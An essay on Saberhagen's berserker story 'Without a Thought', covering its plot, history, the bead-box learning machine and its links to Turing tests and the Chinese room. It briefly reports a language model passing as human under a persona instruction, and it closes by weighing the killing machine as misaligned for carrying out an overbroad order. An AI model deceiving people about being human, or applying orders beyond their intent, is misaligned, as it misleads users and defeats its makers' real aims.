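# Fred Saberhagen's "Without a Thought" and the Berserker's Test of Minds

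## The story and how it came to be written

"Without a Thought" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Fred Saberhagen (1930–2007). The magazine *If* first printed it in January 1963, under the title "Fortress Ship". In the story, a pilot in a space battle must keep appearing competent while an enemy weapon has disabled his mind. The story introduced the berserkers, automated warships that destroy all life, and Saberhagen continued writing about them until 2005. He is still best remembered for them, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Saberhagen, Fred*. The story also contains a workable design for a machine that learns a board game, made only of small boxes and coloured beads.

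### The plot

*Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963) opens with a machine not much smaller in cross section than New Jersey. It carries no living thing. Unknown interstellar empires, now long dead, built it and many others like it for an ancient war and set it to destroy anything that lived. Humans call such a machine a berserker. This one can pound a colonised planet's surface into a hundred-mile-deep cloud of dust and steam in two days, and it has already done so once. Nobody can predict what it will do next, because its builders wanted a random factor to let loose in enemy territory. People think it picks its battle plans from the random decay of atoms in a block of long-lived isotope buried deep inside it.

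Two human ships face the berserker. Del Murray, "sometime computer specialist", flies a one-man fighter, accompanied only by Newton, an alien animal called an aiyan that resembles a large dog with an ape's forelegs and nearly human hands. The larger ship, *Foxglove*, carries a Commander and a Second Officer, both unnamed. Earth's tactics against berserkers call for three ships attacking at once, and the third, *Gizmo*, is about eight hours away. If the two ships attack without it, the berserker will parry their missiles, crush them and go on to another planet. If they withdraw, it can leap out of normal space toward the defenceless colonies of the nearest sun. They therefore have to stay close and stall the berserker until *Gizmo* arrives.

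Stalling is hard because of the berserker's mind weapon, a beam that stops any brain, human or electronic, from planning or predicting, without the victim noticing. The effect comes on slowly. The berserker can keep the beam on for about two hours, then must leave it off for about as long. *Foxglove* is out of range, but Del is not, and force fields have closed in behind his ship so that he can't back away.

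When Del feels the first hint of the beam, he switches off his computers, because the beam is about to make both him and them useless, and tells Newton "Situation Zombie". Newton pulls Del's hands into fetters beside the command chair and takes over the panel. An aiyan cannot learn or create on an abstract level, but it can follow training, and Newton works through a long sequence of control movements that makes the ship feint and dodge as if a competent pilot were flying it. He will not touch the red button that fires the missiles unless he feels deadly pain or finds a dead man in the chair.

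Del, meanwhile, thinks his pet has taken a prank too far. He knows that reciting certain words will free him. He chose a long recitation that begins "Four score and seven" and ends "shall not perish from the earth", like the Gettysburg Address, because nobody under the beam could get through it. He manages the first four words, then starts planning to distract Newton with his favourite toys, hundreds of tiny boxes of coloured beads left over from trading. *Foxglove* supports the bluff by radioing acknowledgements of messages that Del never sent.

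The beam shuts off, and the berserker has not attacked. Saberhagen leaves open whether the bluff fooled it or attacking would have been too predictable. *Gizmo* is now less than four hours away, though the timing is slightly inconsistent, since the wait began at about eight hours and one spell of the beam accounts for only two of them. The Second Officer wants to attack at once, while Del still has his wits. The Commander refuses because two ships have no real chance.

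Then the berserker speaks, in a cracking, adolescent-sounding voice pieced together from recordings of human prisoners. It tells Del that it has invented a game and says, "If you play well enough, I will not kill you right away." The game is a form of checkers with a smaller board and fewer pieces. The two sides will radio their moves to each other, and the berserker will always move first. It takes the Commander about three seconds to realize that the berserker wants to keep checking Del's brain while it turns up the beam, and that it will attack as soon as it is sure the beam is working. The berserker can't use the beam again for almost two hours, and the humans must then survive another two before help arrives.

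During the interval, Del rigs a board with pegged pieces that transmit his side's moves and lighted squares that show the berserker's. He stocks a tape with vaguely aggressive remarks, such as "Get on with the game", for use when he can no longer be trusted to talk. He also works out every position that the animal, Newton, could face, except those reached only through poor early moves, and draws each one on a card with an arrow showing the best move. Newton could easily use this rote table, a complete list with one fixed move for each position.

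Del says "Oh, oh" and stops. Saberhagen doesn't explain why, but describes Del's memory of a simultaneous chess exhibition in which he was one of sixty opponents of the world champion, Blankenship. Del thought his position was unassailable until he saw a checkmate coming, one move too late to prevent it. The Commander, aboard *Foxglove*, works out the reason himself. An animal playing by rote always makes the same move in the same position, while a man makes mistakes, changes his strategy and improves as he plays. From here until *Gizmo* arrives, the reader knows only what the two officers can learn from outside.

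Del's side loses the first game, and as it ends the Second Officer detects the signal that accompanied the mind beam last time. Del's side loses more games, four in all, though not with the same moves each time. Then, after a long wait, a game ends in a draw. The Commander assumes that the beam must be off, but it has been on for most of an hour and is getting stronger. The next results are a loss, a draw, a loss, three draws, a loss and a draw. The berserker increases the power and tries different modulations, but the match still settles into an endless run of draws, as if between two perfect players. The Commander concludes that someone or something "with no functioning mind" is learning to play a game over there.

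*Gizmo* enters normal space five minutes late. The berserker has to use all its energy to meet the attack, and the beam shuts off. Del finishes his recitation, and Newton frees Del's right arm. Del scatters the pieces, roars "Checkmate!" and brings his fist down on the red button.

After the berserker is destroyed, the Commander asks how Newton could have learned the game. "He couldn't, but his toys could," says Del. Del had used a couple of hundred of the bead boxes, each with a different position pasted on its cover and coloured arrows for the possible moves. Newton found the box that matched the board, drew a bead without looking and made the move of that colour. After each loss he threw away the beads he had drawn, which gradually eliminated bad moves.

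Newton, Del's pet, never works out a move. He matches pictures and follows orders, as he does when he flies the ship, and he understands checkers no better in the last game than in the first. The learning is in which beads are left in which boxes, the only thing that changes between games. The method comes from a magazine column by Martin Gardner. In the story, Del says only that the basic idea is a couple of centuries old and that he should have thought of it sooner, since computers are his business. The Commander sees a use for it in any fleet that has to face a mind beam, while Del wonders whether he could rig something up for Blankenship.

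### Boxes first, berserker second

Saberhagen devised the story's game-playing computer before he thought of the berserker. In *The Berserker Story*, a short memoir for the magazine *Algol*, Saberhagen (1977) recalls that the story began in a Chicago apartment in early summer 1962. He had what he considered a "jim-dandy of a story idea": a working, checkers-playing computer that needed only a simplified game board, a few small boxes and a stock of beads. He set the story in interstellar space without thinking about the choice. He was well into the writing before he noticed that he had not named, described or begun to think about the menace his hero was due to destroy on the second-last page. So he improvised a new opening paragraph about a vast fortress with no life in it, and called the thing a berserker.

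Saberhagen (1980) gave this account again in *The Berserker Series*, an introduction he wrote the same year for an anthology of series fiction. He keeps the same order of events but makes the machine's arrival sound stranger. He says it burst out of his subconscious once the plot and setting were ready for it, and that it seemed to him "not so much an invention as a recognition".

Both accounts are Saberhagen's memories of a lucky afternoon some fifteen years earlier, and writers do tidy up such memories. But by 1977 the berserkers had made his name, so he had good reason to place them earlier in the story's invention, yet he didn't. The plot also fits his account. The mind weapon takes away planning and prediction, the two abilities that a board game seems to need, and it works on electronic brains too, so the ship's computer can't play instead. It looks very much as if Saberhagen designed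 the weapon to make the bead boxes necessary.

Saberhagen did not claim to be the first to imagine war machines that nobody can turn off. He wrote that he had not known of an earlier case when he started, but he believed that Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense", from 1948, was one. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* credits him with the term and adds another forerunner, the "Mad Mind" in Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars*, which goes back to a magazine version from 1948.

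Saberhagen called his story "To Move and Win", a stock phrase from chess and checkers problems. Frederik Pohl, who edited *If*, bought it and renamed it "Fortress Ship", shifting the emphasis from the game to the ship. In his acceptance note, which Saberhagen kept, Pohl wrote that he liked the berserker ship "very much" but was "not quite as fond of the rest of the story", because the wild, huge ship had led him to expect more colour and drama than the checkers game provided. Saberhagen wrote in 1977 that he still did not love the new title.

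The magazine paid Saberhagen $50 for the story. Pohl kept urging him to write more berserkers, arguing that a connected series makes a much greater impact on the public than the same number of equally good separate stories. "Fred was perfectly right," Saberhagen conceded. Before 1977 was over, reprints of the first story had earned several times its original fee in that year alone.

### Two titles and a mixed reception

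According to FantLab's *If, January 1963*, the story filled ten pages of that issue, which also carried an instalment of Robert Heinlein's *Podkayne of Mars* and a story by Clifford Simak. The cover illustrated a novelette by Pohl. Judith Merril picked Saberhagen's story for her best-of-the-year anthology in 1964. In 1967 Ballantine published *Berserker*, the first collection of the series, which included the story under the title "Without a Thought". That title puts the emphasis back on the mindless play, which Pohl had cared for less.

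Science Fiction Awards Database's *Fred Saberhagen Titles* lists reprints under both titles. The story appears as "Without a Thought" in Robert Silverberg's *Men and Machines* (1968) and Garyn Roberts's *Prentice Hall Anthology of Science Fiction and Fantasy* (2001). Pohl and his co-editors used "Fortress Ship" in a 1986 retrospective of *If*, as did Isaac Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg in their 1992 volume on the best stories of 1963. Saberhagen and Joan Saberhagen included the story in their anthology of chess fiction, *Pawn to Infinity* (1982). Its title page there gives both names, with "Fortress Ship" as the subtitle, according to Author Wars' *Pawn to Infinity*.

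Critics have mostly sided with Pohl. Dark Worlds Quarterly calls the story "essentially a puzzle story and a very minor piece in the Berserker saga", the kind that *Astounding*, the leading magazine for technically minded science fiction, would have run a decade earlier. On this view, the series gets going only with the second story, "Goodlife", about a man whom a berserker has kept captive since childhood, because Saberhagen focuses more on his characters there and less on a gimmick. SF Encyclopedia is kinder, calling "Without a Thought" "roughly told but memorable".

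The review in Classics of Science Fiction's *The Great SF Stories 25 (1963)* (2022) gives the story three stars and calls it "not a very auspicious beginning", but picks out the boxes and beads as the interesting part. The reviewer also wonders whether Saberhagen knew about computers. He knew enough to see that his boxes were a computer, which is what he calls them in the *Algol* memoir. The reviewer also remarks that three small ships manage to destroy a berserker the size of New Jersey. Saberhagen explains this in the story by saying that centuries of fighting have badly damaged the machine, which would have swept such ships aside a thousand years earlier.

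"Puzzle story" is a fair label, and so is "very minor" if the story is measured against the rest of the series. But there was no series in 1962, and the puzzle is carefully made. The beads appear during the first mind attack, well before anyone mentions a game. Del is openly thankful that the berserker insists on moving first, since that leaves him fewer positions to prepare for. The Commander then explains that any solution must make the play improve, and Newton sits on his couch the whole time with the answer in his hands. The human characters are weaker. The two officers exist mainly to watch a panel and be astonished, and Del has little character beyond his ingenuity, so a reader who doesn't care how the trick works will not find much else of interest.

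## How boxes and beads learn to play checkers

On every turn, Newton matches the board to a box, draws a bead without looking and makes the move that colour stands for. Del has sorted the boxes by move number, so Newton has to search only one group at a time. He leaves each bead outside its box until the game ends.

If Del's side has lost, Newton throws those beads away. Otherwise they go back into their boxes. A loss therefore makes each move he made in that game a little less likely the next time the same position comes up. Bad moves lead to losses more often than good ones do, so their beads should run out sooner.

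The beads lying outside their boxes are the only record of the game, so Newton does not have to remember what he played. He also has to draw the beads without looking, which Del says in Saberhagen's story was the hardest part to teach him in a hurry. An animal that loves sorting coloured beads might well have a favourite colour, and if Newton could see the beads, the play would depend on his preference instead of how many beads of each colour remained.

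### Matchboxes in Edinburgh and New York

Real machines of this kind already existed when Saberhagen began the story. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, had built one out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and named it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), Michie counts 287 different positions that the opening player can meet, treating rotations and reflections of a position as the same, and gives each one a box. To choose a move, the operator shakes the box for the current position and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition catches one bead, whose colour stands for a square on the board.

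After MENACE wins, the operator adds three beads of the colour just played to each box used in the game. After a draw he adds one to each, and after a loss he takes one away. Gardner (1962) describes the first tournament in *How to build a game-learning machine*, his March column for *Scientific American*. Michie played 220 games against the matchboxes over two days. He won easily at first, but by the 20th game MENACE was drawing consistently. He then tried unsound variations to trap it, which worked until the boxes adjusted to those too. He withdrew after losing eight games out of ten.

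Martin Gardner doubted that many readers would collect 300 matchboxes, so he invented a smaller game, hexapawn, that needs only 24. Each side has three pawns on a three-by-three board. Pawns move one square forward and capture diagonally, as in chess. A player wins by reaching the far row, capturing all the enemy pawns or leaving the opponent without a move, and draws are impossible. Gardner's machine, which he called HER (Hexapawn Educable Robot), always moves second. Each box starts with one bead for each legal move. The operator returns all the beads after a win and removes only the bead for HER's last move after a loss. In the typical run that Gardner charts, HER lost 11 of the first 36 games and was then playing perfectly.

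Gardner also mentions NIMBLE, a machine that Stuart Hight built at Bell Telephone Laboratories to play a small version of nim, a game of taking counters from piles. It needed only 18 matchboxes and played almost perfectly after about 30 games. So the basic claim in Saberhagen's story, that boxes and beads can learn a simple game, was already established.

Del's version borrows something from each of the two better-known machines:

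| | MENACE | HER | Del's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Noughts and crosses | Hexapawn | Simplified checkers |
| Boxes | 287 | 24 | About 200 |
| Machine's turn | First | Second | Second |
| Beads of each colour at the start | 4, 3, 2 or 1, fewer in later boxes | 1 | 6 in the box Del shows |
| After a win | Add 3 to each box used | Replace the beads | Replace the beads |
| After a draw | Add 1 to each box used | No draws | Replace the beads |
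| After a loss | Remove 1 from each box used | Remove the last bead only | Remove every bead used |

### Which move to blame

A lost game contains several moves, and the result alone doesn't show which of them lost it. Researchers now call this the credit assignment problem. If Newton makes three good moves and then a terrible one, Del's rule removes a bead for each of the four.

Michie assumed that later moves probably deserve more of the blame for a loss, which he thought agreed with common sense and observations of animals. He built this into MENACE by putting more beads in the boxes for earlier moves. The opening box has four beads in each of three colours, so a loss lowers the chance of repeating that opening only from 4/12 to 3/11. A box for the seventh move of the game has one bead of each colour, so a single loss removes the chosen move from that box.

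He also had a Pegasus 2 computer simulate the matchboxes, at about a game a second. The program stores odds in place of beads and multiplies them after each game, using a larger factor for moves nearer the end. If a move with odds of 2 to 3 leads to a win and the factor is 2, its odds become 4 to 3, and the chance of choosing it rises from 2/5 to 4/7. Larger factors speed up learning, but in Michie's trial runs against a random opponent the program never became infallible. He attributed this to reinforcement so strong that the program settled on some conclusions too early and never fully corrected them.

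Gardner's solution for hexapawn is neater. HER's last move before a defeat must have been a mistake, because the opponent won on the next move, so the operator can safely remove only that bead. If HER later reaches an empty box, every move from that position loses, so it resigns and the operator removes the bead for its previous move. This procedure eliminates bad moves one step at a time, working backward from the end of the game, and never removes a sound move.

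Del's rule is cruder than either, and taken literally it has a flaw. Suppose the opening box starts with six blue beads, and blue is a good move that always leads to the same later position. The box for that position has six orange beads, and orange is a losing move. Each time Newton draws orange there, the loss removes one orange bead and also the blue bead that led to the position. After six such losses both sets of beads are gone, so the boxes have eliminated the losing move only when Newton can no longer reach the position by playing blue. Other good opening moves could disappear the same way, and since Del never adds beads, a box could even run empty in the middle of the match. Saberhagen doesn't say what Newton would do then.

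Del could fix this easily. He mentions six beads of each colour only for a box used on the fourth move, so he may have stocked the earlier boxes more heavily, as Michie did, and he has plenty of beads to add. Rewarding draws would help too. Michie later changed his program to judge each result against the average of past results, so a draw counted as a success while defeats were still the usual outcome. Under that rule, Newton's first draw after a string of losses would have strengthened the moves that produced it, whereas Del's rule leaves them unchanged.

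### One box, worked through

The box that Del shows the Commander is convenient for calculation. I assume that it has arrows in three colours and so starts with 18 beads, six of each colour. I also assume that orange always loses and the other two moves never do, although in the story Del says only that orange leads to a poor position. This avoids the problem of misplaced blame and gives the best possible case for the method.

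On the first visit the chance of drawing orange is 6/18, or one in three. If Newton draws orange, he loses the game and throws the bead away. That leaves five orange beads among 17, so the chance falls to 5/17, or about 29 per cent. After further losses it drops to 4/16, 3/15, 2/14 and 1/13, and then to zero. The other twelve beads always return to the box.

The learning slows down because Newton draws fewer orange beads to throw away as they become rarer. When *k* orange beads remain, the chance of drawing one is *k*/(12 + *k*), so removing the next takes (12 + *k*)/*k* visits on average. The first orange bead takes 3 visits, the second 3.4, the next three 4, 5 and 7, and the last 13, for a total of 35.4.

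Using fewer beads would make learning much faster. The average falls to 8 visits with two beads of each colour, and to 3 with one of each, as in HER. But with only one bead of each colour, a single defeat caused by another move would remove a good move forever. Gardner could use single beads because his rule punishes only the last move. Del punishes every move, so he needs extra beads to keep good moves from being lost this way, and learning takes longer.

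### Two hours is not long enough

Del doesn't have time for 35 games. The beam stays on for about two hours, and the first draw comes after most of an hour, apparently in the fifth game, so each game takes roughly ten minutes. At that pace, 35 games would take almost six hours, and that assumes every game passes through the same box. Most of the couple of hundred boxes would come up much less often.

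The number of defeats is also too small. Removing six orange beads takes exactly six losses, no matter which beads Newton draws. Saberhagen reports seven losses before the match gradually becomes a series of tied games. Seven losses could clear one bad move from one fourth-move box if six of them involved that move from that box. HER needed 11 defeats to learn a much smaller game, even though each defeat removed a move completely.

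The berserker's skill does help Newton's boxes learn. "The better the opponent, the faster the machine learns," Gardner writes of hexapawn. A good player punishes mistakes promptly and tends to keep to a few lines of play, so the same boxes come up repeatedly. Michie found that learning against random play was "an enormously more difficult and time-consuming task", because the learner has to explore far more positions. The berserker chooses its battle plans at random, but it doesn't seem to play checkers that way. It wins the early games and ends up as one of "two perfect players", which gives the boxes the best training available.

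Even so, a dozen visits would on average remove only about half of the orange beads from the box in the example, and lower the chance of the losing move from one in three to about one in five. An observer counting losses and draws might notice the improvement, but play would still be far from perfect. Arthur Samuel, whose program for the IBM 704 computer was the most famous game-learning machine of the time, thought it remarkable that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. His program had to deal with the whole game, but it adjusted the weights of general features of a position, so what it learned from one position could carry over to others. Nothing carries over between Del's boxes, so Newton has to unlearn the same mistake separately in each box where it can occur.

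The method works if the early boxes hold enough beads, but Saberhagen makes the learning happen faster than it would in practice. This is forgivable, because a battle with thirty-five visits to each important box would be dull. He also explains the learning well enough for a reader to check the arithmetic or build the device, while most stories about machines that learn don't explain it at all.

### Did Saberhagen get it from Gardner?

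Saberhagen very probably took his boxes and beads from an earlier source, though the case rests on dates and resemblances. He names no source in either of his 1977 accounts. The omission doesn't prove much either way, particularly as he wrote another memoir of the story for the 1986 retrospective of *If*, which Author Wars' *Memoir (Fortress Ship)* lists.

The dates fit well, since Gardner's column appeared in March 1962 and Saberhagen recalled working on the story in early summer. The column also contains something very close to Saberhagen's starting idea. After hexapawn, Gardner suggests that readers try the same thing with other games on reduced boards, and he prints the smallest board on which checkers is not trivial. He writes that it "should not be difficult" to build a matchbox machine that would learn to play on it. He leaves readers to work out whether either side has a sure win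 or whether two perfect players will draw, as they do in Saberhagen's story, and promises the answer for the following month.

The small details are more telling, because many of them match HER and not MENACE. Michie's machine moves first, picks its beads with a partition and uses colours to stand for squares, while Gardner's moves second and has coloured arrows on its labels. Gardner numbers the positions 2, 4 and 6, after the moves on which they arise, just as Newton has a group of boxes for the fourth move and plays "only even-numbered moves". Gardner also tells his readers to close their eyes, take out one bead and put it on top of the box, which is almost exactly Newton's routine. Saberhagen could in principle have started from Michie's earlier article, published in a British science annual in 1961, but he would have had to make several of the same changes as Gardner independently. Del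 departs from HER by stocking several beads of each colour and by punishing every move of a lost game, but Gardner describes both practices in his account of MENACE.

The story also matches Gardner on chess. Gardner shows the smallest board that still allows every legal chess move, and says that even chess on this board is far too complex for a matchbox machine. Del tells the Commander he is glad the berserker didn't want to play chess, because he "could never have rigged that up".

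Gardner's column may even have contributed to the idea of the berserker. It opens with a quotation from "Moxon's Master", Ambrose Bierce's story about a chess-playing robot that loses to its inventor and strangles him. Gardner also reports the mathematician Norbert Wiener's fear that machines trusted with government decisions might push humanity into a suicidal war. He then explains that many learning machines contain randomizing devices, and that if such a device relies on radioactive decay, the machine's behaviour is "not (most physicists believe) predictable even in principle". Saberhagen's berserker is a killing machine that plays a board game, and people think it draws its battle plans from the decay of atoms in a block of isotope, which makes them "not even in theory predictable".

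This last parallel is weaker evidence than the arrows and the even-numbered moves, because radioactive decay was a standard example of true randomness and murderous robots were common in science fiction. Saberhagen remembered the berserker coming out of his subconscious when the story needed a villain. But his subconscious could plausibly have drawn on a column he had read a few months before, about game-playing machines that kill people and can't be predicted.

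## What the berserker's game tests, and how it differs from Turing's test

The berserker proposes checkers to find out whether its beam is working. It can aim the beam at Del's ship but can't see the effect on him, and if it attacks too soon, he can still fire his missiles. It uses the games to judge when that danger has passed. Good play can only gain Del time, as the berserker more or less admits when it promises not to kill him "right away".

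The experiment lacks a proper baseline. To judge whether the beam is harming Del's play, the berserker needs to know how he plays without it. But the beam comes on just as the first game ends, so the berserker has only that game for comparison. Del's side lost it, and Saberhagen doesn't say whether Del or Newton made the moves. A more careful examiner would have insisted on several games before switching the beam on, which would also have cut into Del's preparation time.

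### The Commander's argument

The berserker never explains how it will judge the play. The standard comes from *Foxglove*'s Commander, who expects a man to make mistakes, vary his play and improve, and an animal working by rote to repeat itself. His conclusion also depends on the berserker looking for these signs and being able to interpret them. He thinks it can interpret them because it has probably heard about aiyans.

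If the Commander is right, flawless play is dangerous, so losing the first four games helps Del more than drawing them would have. Del had already solved the game on his cards, and the later run of draws suggests that neither side can force a win. If Newton had played from that solution, he would have drawn every game, giving the same reply whenever a position recurred.

The claims about human play don't hold for every game, though. Most adults make no mistakes at noughts and crosses and stopped improving at it long ago. Del's version of checkers is small enough for one man to work out in less than two hours, so a healthy Del, playing with his notes beside him, might have produced the same monotonous draws as the rote table. By the Commander's reasoning, the berserker would then have mistaken him for his pet. To avoid that mistake, the berserker needed a game too large for anyone to master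 in an afternoon.

### Cards that seem to learn

Del could also have repaired the cards, though he doesn't consider it. Suppose that for six positions he covers the correct card with one showing a poor move. After every game, Newton throws away one of the covering cards, in an order Del fixed beforehand. To an observer, Del's side would lose some games, change its moves and improve until it drew every time. It would show all the signs the Commander expects of a man, although every correct move was on the table before the match began.

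So apparent learning doesn't prove that anything has learned. A cleverer examiner could still tell these cards from the bead boxes. If the berserker deliberately let Newton draw whenever he made a certain bad move, the boxes would keep the beads for that move, because Newton throws beads away only after a loss, but the card for that move would still vanish on schedule.

The boxes learn, in the sense that the results of earlier games improve their play. Del knows the best moves but doesn't build them into the boxes. The box he shows the Commander started with equal numbers of beads, so nothing in it favoured good play. Newton's side learns from its losses to the berserker how to hold it to a draw.

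### What the berserker gets wrong

On one reading of the ending, the boxes simply fool the berserker into believing that a healthy Del is making the moves. On another, the berserker correctly detects that something aboard the ship is learning, and its only mistake is to assume that whatever can learn checkers can also fight a battle.

The second reading fits the story better. Saberhagen writes that playing "would seem to require a functional brain", and the Commander accepts this as readily as the berserker does. After the first draw, he doubts that the beam is on until the Second Officer convinces him. The berserker knows that its beam is on, but not whether it works. It adds power and tries other modulations, as one would expect from an operator who thinks the equipment is at fault. Still, the reader never learns what the berserker concludes, and a machine with a random factor in its plans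 may have held back for some other reason.

The berserker had other evidence. Del's side takes noticeably longer over its moves, since Newton has to search for a matching box whether the position is easy or hard. A person who discovers that a move loses will usually avoid the same idea in similar positions, which the boxes can't do. Most obviously, the berserker could have questioned Del, though the plot depends on its not doing so. It speaks his language, and his only replies are on tape. Two or three questions about the weather on Earth, each answered with some version of "Get on with the game", should have made it suspicious.

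### The comparison with Turing

The test that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* consists entirely of questioning. He wanted to replace "Can machines think?" with a less vague question, so he described an "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025) report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that, in five-minute tests, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time when the language model was instructed to adopt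 a humanlike persona.

| | Turing's game | The berserker's game |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A human | A machine |
| Who is on trial | A machine, alongside a person for comparison | Del's side alone |
| Evidence | Typed answers to questions on almost any subject | Checkers moves sent by radio |
| What the judge wants to know | Which contestant is the machine | Whether the beam has disabled Del |
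| How a working computer would pass | By seeming human | By playing and learning competently |
| What passing earns | A favourable answer to Turing's substitute for "Can machines think?" | A delay before the attack |

The berserker's game reverses the roles in Turing's test, with a machine as the judge and the human side having to pass. It also groups humans with computers instead of trying to tell them apart. The Commander fears the berserker will find "a dumb animal over there, and not a man or computer". The mind weapon disables both men and computers, and either could fight if it failed.

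Both games give a player the same reason to make mistakes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that wants to pass for a person shouldn't be too quick or accurate at arithmetic, and Newton shouldn't be too good at checkers in the first game.

In the berserker's game, as in Turing's test, a distant judge has to decide about a mind from behaviour alone, and the evidence turns out to be compatible with no working mind at all. *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker*, a review on the blog Skulls in the Stars, calls the first berserker tale "basically a story about a Turing test". Alfonseca (2018), in *Fred Saberhagen versus the Turing Test*, reads it as a criticism of Turing, because the animal succeeds without a single thought. Saberhagen's own memoir of the story doesn't mention Turing,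 however. Alfonseca also goes too far when he says that the berserker wants to discover whether its opponent is human or a more or less automatic device, because a good enough automatic device would worry it just as much.

Del is conscious while the beam is on him, so the summaries that have the berserker looking for a conscious being aboard the ship can't be right either. During the first attack he resents being tied up, chuckles at his own cleverness and wonders what the talk on the radio is about. He would pass a test for consciousness, although he is in no state to fight.

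Stuart Watt's "inverted Turing test" also makes a machine the judge, but it tests the judge, whereas the berserker is testing Del. Watt proposed it in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), and his doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people* (1998), gives the conditions for passing. The machine must tell a person from a machine where a human judge could, and fail where a human judge would. The berserker might have done quite well on Watt's test, as the play that misleads it also misleads the Commander at first. Recent experiments have compared AI judges with people. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues found that the best language model recognised the all-human conversation in a pair 78 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for people. The AI judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogue, did worse than people.

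### Block's machine and Searle's room

Alfonseca credits Newton's play to the man who designed the system, because the animal only obeys orders. The philosopher Ned Block had made the same kind of judgement about a much larger device in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation two parties could type in an hour. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new sentence, using everything typed so far. The machine could pass Turing's test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance.

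Del's rote table is a lookup machine small enough to build, with perhaps a couple of hundred cards. *The Turing Test* (French, 2000), a survey of the debate, objects that Block's version would need at least 10^1500 strings of twenty words, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The two machines also differ on the point that worries the Commander. Block's machine looks up the whole conversation so far, so it can answer the same remark differently the second time and could even imitate a person who is learning. Newton's card depends only on the current position, so he has to repeat himself when a position recurs.

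In principle Del could have copied Block and drawn a card for every possible history of the match, but that would take far too many cards. If the berserker has three choices at each of five moves in a game, and the table fixes Newton's replies, there are 3^5, or 243, possible games, and 243^12, or about 4 × 10^28, possible matches of a dozen games. The bead boxes avoid this problem because they don't need a separate reply for each history.

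This difference also affects who deserves the credit. Block rejects the objection that any machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence. If engineers equipped a machine to learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. Alfonseca's verdict is therefore right for the cards, on which Newton would only repeat Del's choices. It is less convincing for the boxes, because Del designed the procedure but the results of the games determined which beads remained. Block was thinking of general principles of learning, however, which the boxes lack, so their intelligence is probably a little above the toaster's.

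Newton himself is more like the man in John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment from 1980. As French describes it, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room full of rules for matching symbols. Someone outside sends in a question in Chinese. The man uses the rules to find another string of symbols, copies it out and returns it, and the person outside believes that whoever is in the room understands Chinese. Newton also matches marks he doesn't understand, and his moves look like a thinking player's.

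Searle's argument was about understanding, however, which doesn't matter to the berserker. A pilot who fought well without understanding anything would still be a threat to it. The room's answers are also perfect from the start, while the point of Newton's play is that it begins badly and improves. Searle's man understands English, too, and can tell us that he doesn't understand Chinese. Watt argues that the thought experiment depends heavily on readers imagining themselves in the man's place, which is harder to do with a dog-like alien.

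A common reply to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Del's explanation is similar, but he claims only that the boxes learned, which anyone can check by counting the beads. Nobody aboard *Foxglove* raises the separate question of whether the boxes understand checkers.

Newton also fits Turing's description of a "human computer", a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and has no authority to depart from them. Turing explains that digital computers do the same work, and that they don't have to be electrical, since Charles Babbage had planned one made of wheels and cards. Del's electronic computers could surely have found a position in a list, picked a colour at random and crossed it off after a loss. That takes no more planning than Newton does, so it isn't clear why the mind weapon's beam should stop a computer from doing it. Saberhagen avoids this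 problem by saying that nobody knows how the weapon works.

### The test that Del has to pass himself

While the berserker tests Del's side by radio, Newton tests Del in the cabin. To open the fetters, Del must recite the Gettysburg Address, Abraham Lincoln's speech of 1863. It has only about 270 words, and a healthy person can learn it by heart. Under the beam, Del still knows that he has something to say and how it begins, so he seems to have kept the words but lost the ability to stick to his purpose long enough to say them.

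By the Commander's standard, this is an odd way to recognise a working mind. Del has to say the same words in the same order every time, so Newton accepts the sort of rote performance that would supposedly give an animal away at checkers. A tape recorder might manage it, and the officers on *Foxglove* could read the speech aloud over the radio if Newton would accept it from them.

When the boxes play checkers for Del, they hide his condition from an enemy. He can't delegate the recitation in the same way, because its only purpose is to find out whether Del himself has recovered. Having someone else recite for him would be foolish, since Newton would free a man who couldn't plan and who was sitting within reach of the missile button. Del has no reason to cheat while his mind is sound, and under the beam he can't plan well enough to do it, as his attempt to distract Newton shows.

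Saberhagen returned to the subject of proving oneself in "Inhuman Error", which *Analog* printed in October 1974. In his 1975 collection *The Book of Saberhagen*, he titled the story *WHAT DO YOU WANT ME TO DO TO PROVE IM HUMAN STOP*. The title reads like a telegram from a human who, like Del, has to satisfy a distant judge.

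## How far the berserkers are misaligned machines

A machine can kill people for different reasons. It may disobey its makers' order to stop. It may obey an order that covers more than its makers meant, as when generals who want one enemy dead tell it to destroy everything alive. Or it may do exactly what its makers wanted, because they wanted something terrible. The machine is misaligned in the first two cases, because it pursues goals that differ from what its makers wanted, but in the third it is aligned with them.

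Nothing in the 1963 story suggests that the berserker disobeyed its makers. Saberhagen writes that ancient warlords gave it a "basic command", which it is still carrying out. He doesn't say how the warlords died, but they lived so long ago that their deaths hardly need explaining. After Del's missiles blow the machine to gas, Saberhagen calls it a "legacy of ancient evil", which suggests that its makers were terrible.

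The order also seems careless. The makers meant to release the machine in the enemy's territory, "to do what damage it might", but the command, as Saberhagen gives it, doesn't mention territory. They seem to have relied on where they released the machine to keep themselves safe. The machine is still within its orders when it destroys a human colony, even though the war ended before anyone on Earth could have heard of it and the attack serves no purpose its makers ever had.

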